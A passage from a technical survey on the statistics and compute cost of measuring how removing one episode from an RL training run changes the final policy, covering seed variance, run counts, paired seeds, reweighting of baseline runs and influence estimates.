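| *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* | Accuracy on Countdown | 4 | 7.7% twice, 43–47% twice |

Scores averaged over several benchmarks vary little across runs, partly because random differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. Behavior can vary much more than the score. In the *QLPO* runs, the standard deviation was half a percentage point for accuracy and 12% of the mean for response length.

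In the Countdown runs, training either worked or collapsed, so the standard deviation is about 22 points and no run ended near the mean of 26.4%. A collapse can also be temporary. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a reward for partly correct answers led to a deep collapse between steps 130 and 190 with one seed, but with another seed, in a longer run, it gave the best score of the three rewards compared. The spread between runs therefore also depends on when training stops. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two 200-step runs ended at accuracies of 0.470 and 0.503. One had peaked at step 150, while the other was still improving at the end.

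Fine-tuning experiments also show large differences in behavior between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Every run reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used two seeds per model to test whether training on insecure code made models misaligned more generally. For three models, the effect was statistically significant with one seed but not the other, and for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the estimate changed sign between seeds.

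Some training is far more predictable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds at each of several learning rates. At each rate where training collapsed, all three runs collapsed in the same batch, and their average rewards before the collapse differed by at most 0.02. If redrawing every episode with a new seed barely changes when a run collapses, changing a single episode is unlikely to change it much either.

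Most of these standard deviations come from three runs, which is too few to plan an experiment. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. With six runs, it still runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so its 95% interval spans a factor of about 15. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which used six runs of each speech model to estimate the seeds needed to compare them, describes its figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. *CRAX* (2026), which ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated control tasks, warns that using few seeds can understate the variance.

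Runs in seed experiments also differ from the start of training, whereas baseline runs share all the training before the episode. The spread between baseline runs is therefore usually smaller than seed experiments suggest, especially when the episode comes late in training.

### Noise in supervised leave-one-out retraining

Even when the dataset is fixed, variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, retrained small image classifiers with one training image removed at a time, using ten different sets of initial parameters and keeping five late checkpoints from each run. They then tested whether each removal measurably changed the loss on each test image. The average p-value was 0.331 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for a set of 500 small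 photographs, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the removals had no effect, the p-values should average about 0.5, so the 0.692 suggests that the test is only a rough guide.

When all runs started from the same parameters and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. This setup is closer to ours, because our baseline and removal runs start from the same restored learner. But the improvement depended on model size. With a larger vision transformer, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.786, even though the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found training images whose effects stood out from the noise, but such images were rare.

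Later work has mostly dealt with retraining noise by averaging over runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this noise often hides the effect of a single item, and describes an expected leave-one-out effect that averages over repeated training. *LoRIF* uses 50 seeds per passage for the same reason. Sampling fresh rollouts adds more noise, but it can also make the effect larger, as in the urn example.

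### The number of runs for a given effect

Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviations of the target over baseline runs and removal runs, and $\delta$ the size of the true total effect. With $n$ independent runs in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{n}}$$

A test at the 5% level reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there is no effect, this happens 5% of the time. We also want the test to detect a real effect 80% of the time, which is its *power*. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time, so the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting $\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

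$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2)}{\delta^2}$$

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same rule for the standard deviation of paired differences, with 7.85 rounded to 8. If both groups have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the unrounded formula becomes $n\approx 15.7\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$.

| Size of effect | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16 |
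| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

In the bandit where replay gave the wrong sign, removing the first win lowered the expected final $p$ by 0.237. This is a large effect for one episode, but most runs end with $p$ near 0 or 1, so the standard deviations of the final $p$ in the two groups are 0.48 and 0.42. Detecting the effect takes about 57 runs in each group.

If results vary as much between runs as they did in *QLPO*, 16 runs in each group would be enough to detect a change of half a point in average accuracy, but detecting a 1% change in response length would take about 2,100. For the Countdown model, detecting a five-point change in accuracy would take about 300.

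When the target is whether the final policy hacks, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of hacking. Detecting a fall in $p$ from 90% to 40% takes about 11 runs in each group, while detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700.

These numbers of runs are enough to detect an effect but not to measure it precisely. At 80% power, the standard error is 36% of the effect. Reducing it to 10% takes almost 13 times as many runs.

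Measuring the target on too few test episodes adds further noise. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. If a policy solves half its problems, its score on 1,000 answers has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. If the true spread between runs is 0.5 points, this could multiply the required number of runs by 11. Testing each policy on 32,000 answers would reduce the factor to about 1.3, and extra test answers usually take much less compute than extra training. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a grid world, separates evaluation noise from the variance between training seeds. It divides the evaluation noise by the number of test maps and repetitions, but more testing does not reduce the variance between seeds.

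Late episodes can be easier or harder to measure than early ones. In the urn, detecting the effect of removing the ball added after a red first draw takes about 40 runs in each group. For the 98th draw, from an urn with about equal numbers of each color, it takes about 1,560. The final share varies less between runs that start from that point, but the effect of one ball has shrunk even more. In the version of the urn where each draw moves the share by a fixed fraction, here 1%, detecting the effect of an episode at a share of 1/2 takes about 4,600 runs with 300 rounds left, but about 160 with ten left.

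### How large a typical effect can be

The spread between complete runs limits the size of a typical effect. As we saw, replacing the whole batch of round $t$ changes the expected target by $m_{t-1}-m_t$, the difference between successive baseline averages. Given everything before the round, this change averages zero, so the changes in different rounds are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add up to at most $\sigma^2$, the variance of the final target over complete runs.

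Suppose a run has 300 rounds of 64 episodes, or 19,200 episodes. If the effects of replacing single episodes in a batch roughly add up, their mean square is at most $\sigma^2/19{,}200$. A typical effect is then no larger than $\sigma/139$, or about 0.7% of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size for an early episode would take about 300,000 runs in each group.

But effects may be very unequal. If one episode in a hundred accounts for all the variance, a typical effect among those episodes is about 7% of a standard deviation, and measuring it takes about 3,000 runs. Under the same assumption, a run can contain on average at most one episode whose replacement moves the target by a full standard deviation. Redundant episodes, such as the two hacks in the previous section, violate the assumption, as do episodes that matter only in combination. Suppression also removes what the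 policy would have learned from an average episode, and the limit doesn't cover that part of the effect.

### Choosing the largest effect exaggerates it

Someone looking for the cause of a behavior will probably test many episodes and report the one with the largest estimated effect. Suppose none of the 64 episodes in a round has any effect. With 16 runs in each group and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, each estimate has a standard error of 0.18 points. On average, the largest of the 64 estimates will be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, an apparent effect of 0.46 points. If none of the 19,200 episodes in all the rounds has any effect, the largest apparent effect will be about 0.74 points, and about 960 episodes will be significant at the 5% level by chance.

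Reporting only the effects that pass the test also makes real effects look too large, because smaller estimates don't reach the threshold. When the true effect equals one standard error, the estimates that pass are on average 2.5 times its size. At 80% power, they average only about 12% too large.

Choosing the best training run causes the same problem. In *Never Stop Thinking*, three runs averaged 64%, 73% and 72% on three measures, while the best run scored 72%, 80% and 80%. The paper reports the averages for this reason.

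A stricter test prevents most false discoveries. Requiring an estimate to be at least 4.7 standard errors from zero keeps the chance of even one false positive among 19,200 episodes below 5%, but keeping 80% power then takes about four times as many runs. It takes less compute to use the initial estimates only to choose a few candidates, then measure those again with new baseline and removal runs. The second estimates are unbiased as long as they leave out the runs used to choose the candidates. We can also choose the items before computing any scores, as in the *LoRIF* experiment.

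We should also fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result passes the test raises the chance of a false positive above 5%. The plan for *Memory or a Clock?* listed all 30 training seeds before any run started.

### What the runs cost

To retrain without an episode from round $t$ of the 300-round run, we have to generate 64 new episodes in each of the $300-t$ rounds that follow. Doing this once for every episode takes

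$$64\times 64\times\sum_{t=1}^{300}(300-t)=64\times 64\times 44{,}850\approx 184\text{ million}$$

new episodes, as many as in about 9,570 full runs. With 32 repeats, the cost is about 306,000 full runs. This would detect only effects of 0.7 standard deviations or more.

The baseline runs add little to this, because all 64 episodes of a round can share them. Thirty-two baseline runs for every round take as much computing as about 4,800 full runs, whereas separate baseline runs for each episode would double the total. Each shared run improves 64 comparisons, so the most efficient number of baseline runs is about eight (the square root of 64) times the number of removal runs per episode. With 256 baseline runs per round, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 0.53 standard deviations, for about 11% more computing. However, sharing baseline runs means the estimates are not independent.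 If the baseline average is too high by chance, all 64 removals look more harmful than they are.

Doubling the number of rounds doubles both the number of episodes to test and the average length of a rerun, so the total computation quadruples. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for algorithms that store and reuse old experience. These algorithms typically add one experience in each of their $I$ training iterations. Retraining from scratch once for each experience, with that experience left out, therefore takes about $I^2$ iterations, and $I$ is usually between a thousand and a million. These reruns use the stored experiences and sample nothing new, so the computation grows quadratically even for fixed-history replay.

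For a simulated humanoid robot, they estimate that leave-one-out retraining would take more than 462 days, while their own method, which needs no retraining, takes a day or two. That estimate appears to be far too low if each retraining leaves out a single experience. It is about 300 times as long as one run of their method, and training lasted 300 epochs of 5,000 iterations, so it matches one retraining per epoch. At the same speed, retraining once for each of the 1.5 million experiences would take several thousand years.

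Even a single run can take a lot of compute for a language model. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours to train one 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and up to 16,000 for each of the smaller runs comparing training methods. They also cite 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model.

Measuring the effect of one episode from near the start of a 16,000-GPU-hour run, with 16 baseline runs and 16 removal runs, would take 512,000 GPU-hours. That is more than the roughly 400,000 that Khatri and colleagues report for their whole study, and it would detect only effects of at least one standard deviation. Detecting an effect of a hundredth of a standard deviation would take about 5 billion GPU-hours, or nearly six years on 100,000 GPUs.

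## Retraining designs that need fewer runs

When we remove one episode at a time, each removal run gives us information about only that episode. Other designs get more information from each run or reduce the noise between runs, but several of them measure something slightly different.

### Removing episodes in groups

Suppose we want the effects of all 64 episodes in a round. Each run can leave out a random half of them, and we then fit the model

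$$F = m + \sum_{i=1}^{64} x_i\,\tau_i + \text{noise}$$

where $F$ is the final target, $x_i$ is 1 if the run left out episode $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tau_i$ is the effect of removing that episode. Every run counts toward every estimate, because it either kept or removed each episode.

Testing a single episode for an effect of half a standard deviation takes 63 runs in each group, or 126 in total. If each run leaves out half the batch, 128 runs can test all 64 episodes about as precisely, provided that every pair of episodes is left out together in exactly a quarter of the runs. If we pick the halves at random, estimating the effects by regression takes about 190 runs. Removing the episodes one at a time would take about 2,500 runs, even if the tests share baseline runs.

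The saving depends on the episodes' effects adding up. The regression estimates an episode's average effect when a random half of the batch is also missing. In the earlier example with two redundant hacks, removing either one alone changed almost nothing, while removing both lowered the probability of hacking by 95 percentage points. The regression would estimate that removing each hack lowers the probability by about 47 points. The two estimates add up to roughly the right effect for removing both hacks, but each is wrong for removing one alone. Leaving out only an eighth of the batch keeps the runs closer to the original update but takes about 2.3 times as many runs. We could also add a term to the regression for every pair of episodes, but 64 episodes form 2,016 pairs, so we would need more than 2,000 runs.

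The groups also have to come from a single round, because removing an episode replaces all the recorded episodes of later rounds.

Liu and colleagues removed groups of records in their robot tests because the effect of a single record is tiny compared with the randomness of the environment. They used 100 subsets of 4,096 records, with 32 retraining runs per subset over two consecutive rounds of PPO. They averaged the results over three seeds, for a total of 9,600 runs per robot.

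If the effects of single records have random signs and similar sizes, the total effects of subsets of 4,096 records vary about 64 times as much (the square root of 4,096). But 100 subsets are far too few to recover thousands of separate effects, so they could only test summed scores.

Each record is a time step, so removing a random subset takes scattered steps out of many episodes and rarely removes a whole episode. A round on these robots has only 4,096 time steps, so the subsets were probably drawn from the separate uses of those steps in PPO's 20 passes. If so, each subset was about 5% of the first round's 81,920 uses.

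The experiment also covers very little of a training run. Each retraining collected one new round of data, so the 9,600 retrainings for one robot needed about as much sampling as 19 full runs of 500 rounds. Continuing each retraining from an early round to the end of training would have taken nearly 9,600 full runs. Language-model training can be larger still. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes runs of 1,000 rounds with 4,096 complete answers in each, so a single answer is one of about 4.1 million.

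Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs for the single removals on FrozenLake. Even with 256 runs in each group, we could reliably detect only effects of at least a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Sharing random numbers between runs

If baseline run $i$ and removal run $i$ use the same random numbers, some of their luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is

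$$\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2-2\rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_1}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the final targets of paired runs. *FlowCred* (2026) applies the same formula to comparisons between candidate prompts for a text-to-video model. If both groups have the same standard deviation, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 halves it, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. Pairing gains nothing when the correlation is zero and makes the estimate worse when it is negative.

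The correlation can be very high even when the random numbers affect an entire training run. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one training objective, the paired estimate of the change in wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave a wider interval, from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

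We should expect less from pairing baseline and removal runs than Sharma's results imply. Sharma suggests that each seed led training toward one of a few tax regimes, whether or not the government could pay a basic income, but those seeds also set the starting conditions. Our runs all start from the same restored learner, so they already share any luck from before that point, and pairing can only cancel luck from later rounds.

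The correlation usually falls once the two runs take different actions, partly because their random numbers no longer line up. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem in disease models by giving each kind of decision a separate stream of random numbers, reset to a known position at every time step. In some applications this cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

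For a language model, we could derive each random number from the round, the problem, the attempt and the token's position. The two runs' random numbers would then line up again at the start of each new attempt.

The policies themselves also drift apart, which better bookkeeping can't prevent. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between two distributions over the next token, which is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) proves that two Gumbel samplers with shared noise choose the same token with probability at least

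$$\frac{1-D}{1+D}$$

At $D=0.0001$ per token, two 1,000-token answers have at least an 82% chance of matching completely. At $D=0.001$ this guaranteed minimum falls to 14%, and no way of sharing random numbers could raise the chance above 37%. After the first different token, the same random numbers apply to two different sentences, so the rest of the two answers has much less in common.

Suppose two runs share their data for the first few rounds and then behave as if their random numbers were independent. The correlation $\rho$ between their results is the share of the final variance that comes from those shared rounds. If 300 rounds contribute equally and the runs diverge after five, $\rho$ is about 0.017, so pairing saves less than 2% of the runs.

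Pairing helps much more in the urn example from earlier. With shared random numbers, the correlation between the two red shares is about 0.71 after one draw and stays there after thousands. Some draws differ, but a low random number gives red in both urns, even when their red shares are far apart. Pairing therefore reduces the experiment from 40 runs in each group to about 13 pairs. In the two-round bandit where replay gave the wrong sign, the correlation is 0.58, and pairing reduces the experiment from 57 runs in each group to 24 pairs.

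Runs can also diverge without any change in their data. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, slightly altered one copy, and continued training both with identical batches and random numbers. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies end in different low-loss regions. The same change had much less effect later, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones. This was supervised training, and networks in different regions can perform equally well, so their rewards might still be correlated. Still, the result suggests that pairing will work better for late episodes than for early ones.

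When runs rarely diverge, a small experiment can miss the future-data term entirely. If the two runs take different actions before training ends in one pair out of 50, an experiment with 20 pairs has a 67% chance of containing no such pair.

Sharing random numbers also helps when we measure the final policies, though it reduces only the noise from testing, not the noise from training. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared language models on multiple-choice questions and other benchmarks. Sharing the sampling noise reduced the number of answers needed by 40% in one comparison of a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model, and by up to 75% for very similar models. It made essentially no difference for very different models.

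### Starting from checkpoints and stopping early

Starting every run from a stored checkpoint avoids repeating the rounds before the episode, which make up half of training on average. The estimates in the previous section already assume this. Developers do something similar when they compare training methods. For example, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compares ways of combining the loss by continuing from the same step-900 checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model. This measures the effect of switching methods at step 900, which may differ from the effect of using a method throughout training. That limitation doesn't apply to an episode's total effect, which is defined with everything up to the episode held fixed.

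Saving a checkpoint every round requires a lot of storage. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the parameters and Adam's two running averages take about 96 GB at four bytes per number, so 300 checkpoints would need about 29 TB. Saving one only every tenth round reduces this to about 2.9 TB, and we can recover any other round's checkpoint by training forward from the last saved one on at most nine recorded batches.

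We could also branch again later, by taking one removal run through 50 rounds and starting several continuations from there. The continuations share the luck of those 50 rounds, so averaging them doesn't remove it. If the early and late parts cost $c_e$ and $c_l$ and contribute variances $V_e$ and $V_l$, the most efficient number of continuations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_l\,c_e}{V_e\,c_l}}$$

When variance and compute are both proportional to the number of rounds, this equals 1, so branching again gains nothing. It helps only if the later rounds account for a larger share of the variance than of the compute.

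Another way to save computing is to drop episodes that look unimportant after a first round of runs. Suppose we test 64 episodes for effects of half a standard deviation, against a baseline average that is already precise. We want 80% power and at most a 5% chance of any false positive. Testing every episode fully takes about 71 removal runs each, or 4,544 in total. We can instead give each episode 24 runs, keep the 16 with the largest estimates, and test those with 72 new runs each. This takes 2,688 runs, about 41% fewer, for roughly the same power. Both designs measure the same effect, but in the two-stage design an important episode has about a 10% chance of being dropped after the first stage.

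Shortening the runs saves more compute, but it measures the effect on an intermediate policy instead of the final one. The two effects can have opposite signs, as with the two LunarLander samples, and a short run could miss an effect that develops slowly.

We can do somewhat better by using complete baseline runs to learn how to predict the final target from intermediate measurements, then applying that predictor to shortened removal runs. This works only if the measurements capture every way the removal affects the outcome. If removing an episode changes how readily the policy will discover a hack in round 200, we may see no sign of that change in the policy's average reward in round 20.

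### Letting later data respond for only $L$ rounds

Rege defines an effect between fixed-history replay and the total effect. The altered policy collects the data for the next $L$ rounds. After that, the data come from the policy a learner would have if it had kept the episode and trained on the same history. The altered learner continues training on those data until the end.

We train two learners side by side on the same data: the altered learner and a companion that kept the episode. The altered learner acts for $L$ rounds, then the companion acts for the rest of training, and we measure the target on the altered learner's final policy. Setting $L=0$ gives the average fixed-history effect, and $L=T-t$ gives the total effect. Values in between measure how much the episode would matter if it could influence data collection for only $L$ rounds.

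The runs are no shorter, and each one trains two learners. The design reduces sampling when we combine it with shared seeds. If the altered learner takes the same actions as the paired baseline run for $L$ rounds, the companion is then identical to the baseline learner and would collect the same later episodes, so we can skip the sampling and train the altered learner on the baseline run's recorded batches. In the earlier language-model example, where each round had a 40% chance of containing a different token, 60% of pairs would need no new episodes after round $L$ if $L=1$, but only 8% would if $L=5$. Reusing the batches also requires software that produces identical results on every run.

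Rege gives an exact expression for what the shortened design leaves out. Let $I$ be the first-order influence and $I_L$ its counterpart when later data respond for $L$ rounds. Then

$$I-I_L=\sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\Xi_s],\qquad \Xi_s=\sum_{z}\dot K_s(z)\,\bigl[V_{s+1}(z)-V_s\bigr]$$

Here $\dot K_s(z)$ is the rate at which giving the episode more weight changes the probability of collecting data $z$ in round $s$, given the history so far. $V_s$ is the baseline learner's expected final target before that round, and $V_{s+1}(z)$ is its expected final target after it has trained on $z$. Both expectations are over baseline continuations. Each later round adds one part to the future-data term, and the design omits the parts after the first $L$ rounds. The identity is exact for small changes in the episode's weight but not for full removal.

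The omitted part can be large. In the bandit where both levers always pay and the target is the final log-odds, an early win keeps its full influence forever, while replay loses a fraction $\eta$ of it per round. With $n$ rounds left, the omitted share of the influence is

$$(1-\eta)^L-(1-\eta)^n$$

At a learning rate of 0.01 with 500 rounds left, $L=50$ captures only about 40% of the influence, and capturing 90% takes 223 rounds.

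To choose $L$ in advance, Rege applies the earlier bound on the future-data term to the omitted rounds alone. For a tolerated error $\tau$, we take the smallest $L$ for which

$$B\sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1}\rho_u\Bigr)L_s\,\Delta_s\le\tau$$

The symbols mean the same as before, so $\rho_u$ is the stretch factor of round $u$, not a correlation, and $L_s$ is the sensitivity of the data, which is unrelated to the depth $L$.

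The rule helps only if updates shrink differences. If every update shrinks them by 10% and the other factors stay constant, the omitted part of the bound falls below 1% of the whole after 44 rounds. If updates leave differences unchanged, reaching 1% takes 99% of the remaining rounds. If every update increases differences by 10% in a long run, reaching 1% takes all the remaining rounds.

For neural networks, these constants are mostly unknown. Rege works them out only for a bandit. Finding $\Delta_s$, the range of expected outcomes, requires the expected result of training after every possible batch, which is harder to measure than the total effect itself. Liu and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, which gives a rough limit on the stretch factors. If we treat their updates as plain gradient descent with 20 steps per round, the general bound allows a difference to grow by a factor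 of about 74 per round on Ant and 1.14 on HalfCheetah. Real differences may well shrink, because these are worst cases and the actual training used Adam. But with either factor, following the rule would mean almost no truncation.

Without usable constants, we could raise $L$ until the estimate stops changing. Each comparison would need enough runs to detect a small difference between the estimates at two values of $L$. A stable estimate at $L=10$ could still miss a change in the data that affects the outcome only in round 200.

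## Estimating the total effect without retraining

In all the designs so far, the altered policy generates new episodes. The estimators below use data we already have, either from a set of baseline runs or from the recorded run alone.

### Reweighting baseline runs

Rege proves that we can recover the total effect from baseline runs if the learner affects later data only through its actions. Each round then consists of a task $x$, an action $a$ and a reward $r$. Tasks and rewards may depend on earlier tasks, actions and rewards, but not on the learner's parameters. The probability of a continuation is a product of task, action and reward probabilities, and removing an episode changes only the action probabilities. If we divide the continuation's probability in removal runs by its probability in baseline runs, everything else cancels:

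$$\Lambda(c)=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\theta_s^{-}}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the baseline learner's state in round $s$, and $\theta_s^{-}$ is the state of the altered learner after training on the same continuation $c$. The expected target over removal runs is then an average over baseline runs:

$$\Psi_t^{-1}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Lambda(c)\,F(\theta_{T+1}^{-}(c))\bigr]$$

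The factor $F(\theta_{T+1}^{-}(c))$ is the result of fixed-history replay. We replay each baseline run without the episode, measure the target, and multiply it by the weight $\Lambda$. This requires no new sampling, but the altered learner still has to train on every recorded batch.

We can check the formula on the two-round bandit where replay gave the wrong sign. In round 2, the policy pulls left with probability 1/2 if it trained on the first win and 1/4 if it didn't. A left pull therefore has a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and a right pull has a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying each outcome's baseline probability by its weight and its replayed final $p$ gives

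$$0.5\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.9990+0.475\cdot 1.5\cdot 0.0226+0.025\cdot 1.5\cdot 0.2500\approx 0.275$$

This matches the result of fresh sampling, so the total effect comes out at the correct −0.237.

The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that every continuation the altered policy could produce must be possible in a baseline run. A language model gives every token some probability, but many samplers discard unlikely tokens. If the sampler keeps only the 50 likeliest tokens and removing the episode moves a token from 51st place to 50th, no baseline run contains that token at that point, so reweighting misses every answer that uses it there. In their experiment on reducing a language model's toxicity, Liu and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, which avoids this problem.

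### Which training setups qualify

Most training on mathematics and code should qualify, because the tasks come from a fixed list and an automatic checker scores the answers. The toxicity experiment also qualifies, because its prompts came from a fixed dataset and a frozen classifier scored the continuations.

Tasks can also depend on recorded results. For example, a curriculum that repeats the problems the policy failed in the last round meets Rege's condition, because the same record always leads to the same choice of problems. Software that chooses tasks using the current parameters doesn't meet it. But if we know the rule for choosing, we can compute the ratio by which removing the episode changes the probability of each choice, and include that ratio in the weight. Similarly, if the policy grades its own answers, we can have the altered policy regrade the recorded answers during replay.

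The serious problem arises when the training data depends on the model in a way we don't know. Suppose users try the latest model in a chat product, and their experience affects the training prompts they write. If nobody records those conversations, we can't calculate which prompts they would have written after trying the altered model.

Rege proves that baseline runs can't in general determine the total effect when tasks or rewards depend on the learner in an unknown way. The proof reuses the family of environments with parameter $\gamma$, which have identical baseline runs but different total effects, and treats the outcome of round 2 as a reward. Only one action is possible, so knowing the action probabilities doesn't help.

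### How fast the weights become useless

Even in a setup that qualifies, the theorem only guarantees the right answer from unlimited baseline runs, and the recorded run supplies a single continuation. In the bandit, one run would give an estimate of 0.50, 0.03 or 0.38 for the removal average, depending on the outcome of round 2. The average over many runs is 0.275.

Long runs are worse because the weight is a product over every later action. Its logarithm is a sum, which is roughly normal if many actions contribute. If that sum has variance $v$, then $n$ reweighted runs give only about as much precision as $n e^{-v}$ ordinary ones. This is about a third of $n$ at $v=1$, but only about $n/22{,}000$ at $v=10$. At $v=10$ the average weight is still 1, but the median is 0.007, so a small experiment would usually put the removal average much too close to zero. A variance of just 0.001 per answer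 adds up to about 0.5 in a round of 512 answers and passes 10 after 20 rounds.

The noise also depends on the quantity being estimated. In the urn from earlier, suppose we remove the ball added after a red first draw, and $k$ of the next $n$ draws are red. The weight is $(n+2)/(2(k+1))$, and the altered urn's final red share is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Their product is always 1/2, the correct removal average, so a single recorded run of any length is enough. The cancellation holds for the red share but not, for example, for the chance that the share ends above 90%.

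Reweighting can be far more efficient than retraining when removal barely changes the policy. Suppose removal changes each sampled token's probability by two parts in a million, up or down, and each round has 512,000 tokens. As shown earlier, two runs with shared seeds would then have about a 40% chance per round of sampling a different token. If the difference stays this small while both learners train on the same data, the weights after 300 rounds have a standard deviation of 2.5%. The part of the total effect that comes from changed data is the covariance between the weights and the replayed targets, so it can't exceed 2.5% of the targets' standard deviation.

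If the correlation between weights and targets is 0.1, that part is only 0.25% of a standard deviation. Detecting it would take about 2.5 million fresh runs in each group. Reweighting would take about 800 baseline runs, which all the episodes of a round could share, plus separate replays for each episode. These figures assume exact arithmetic. Many language models train in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, and its rounding errors would be much larger than the differences we want to measure.

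We can also multiply the ratios for only the first $L$ later rounds. The result is exactly the effect Rege would have if later data responded for only $L$ rounds. A small $L$ keeps the weights stable.

### Simulating the altered learner from logs

We can build a new run for the altered learner out of recorded episodes instead of reweighting whole runs. In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2016), Mandel, Liu and colleagues developed three simulators that do this, to test a learning algorithm on old data before deploying it. They note that reweighting has unusably high variance over hundreds of time steps.

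Their simplest simulator groups the logged outcomes by situation and action. When the learner chooses an action, the simulator draws an outcome from the matching group, shows it to the learner, and never uses it again. This works even if we don't know the policy that produced the log.

The other two use rejection sampling, one for single actions and one for whole episodes. The episode version accepts a recorded episode $e$ with probability

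$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(e)}{M\,\pi_{\text{log}}(e)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value that the ratio of the two probabilities can take. If the simulator rejects the episode, it restores the learner to its earlier state and tries the next one. The accepted episodes have exactly the distribution that the learner would have produced itself, and on average one in $M$ passes.

All three simulators stop when they run out of suitable data, which can bias the results. Mandel and colleagues describe a log that contains one action 99% of the time, while the learner being tested picks it half the time. A simulation lasts longer when the learner picks the common action, so later averages overrepresent such simulations. Keeping $M$ fixed in the episode version removes this bias from its estimates, but that version then usually accepted hardly any episodes.

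The simulators also use a lot of data. In a test with records from 11,550 players of an educational game, where each episode had at most four decisions, the episode version simulated about 260 episodes on average before it stopped. In a toy task with 20 steps per episode, the episode version did much worse than the two versions that work one step at a time.

Language-model answers are much longer. If removal can raise each token's probability by at most 0.1%, $M$ is at most 2.7 for a 1,000-token answer. If the limit is 1%, $M$ can reach 21,000.

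The guarantee also requires that a single fixed policy produced the log, but the policy that produces a training log changes every round. We can handle this by filling round $s$ of the simulation only from round $s$ of the recorded run, since one known policy produced that batch. Whenever the simulator rejects a recorded answer, we can sample a new one from the altered policy, so the simulation never has to stop. This is a removal run that reuses some recorded text, and it takes more compute as the altered policy and the recorded one diverge.

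### Following a small change through training

Liu and colleagues' estimator, RL-IF, needs only the recorded run. It calculates how very slightly reducing a sample's weight would change the parameters, then tracks that change through every later update.

Suppose we reduce the weight of one use of a sample $z^*$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=1$ means removal. Let $\Delta$ be the rate at which the parameters change with $\varepsilon$. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z^*)$ for this sample, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ the size of the minibatch and $\ell$ the loss. Right after the step, we therefore have

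$$\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z^*)$$

Step $j$ of a later round is

$$\theta_j=\theta_{j-1}-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta_{j-1},x)$$

A change in the parameters affects this step in two ways. Even on the same data, the gradient is different at a different point. The Hessian $H_j$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss summed over the minibatch, describes how fast the gradient changes. This part multiplies $\Delta_{j-1}$ by

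$$A_j=I-\frac{\eta}{b}H_j$$

The data also change, because a slightly different policy collected them. Let $P_\beta(x)$ be the probability of sample $x$ when a policy with parameters $\beta$ collects the data, and write $g(x)$ for its gradient. Since $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, the average gradient changes with $\beta$ at the rate

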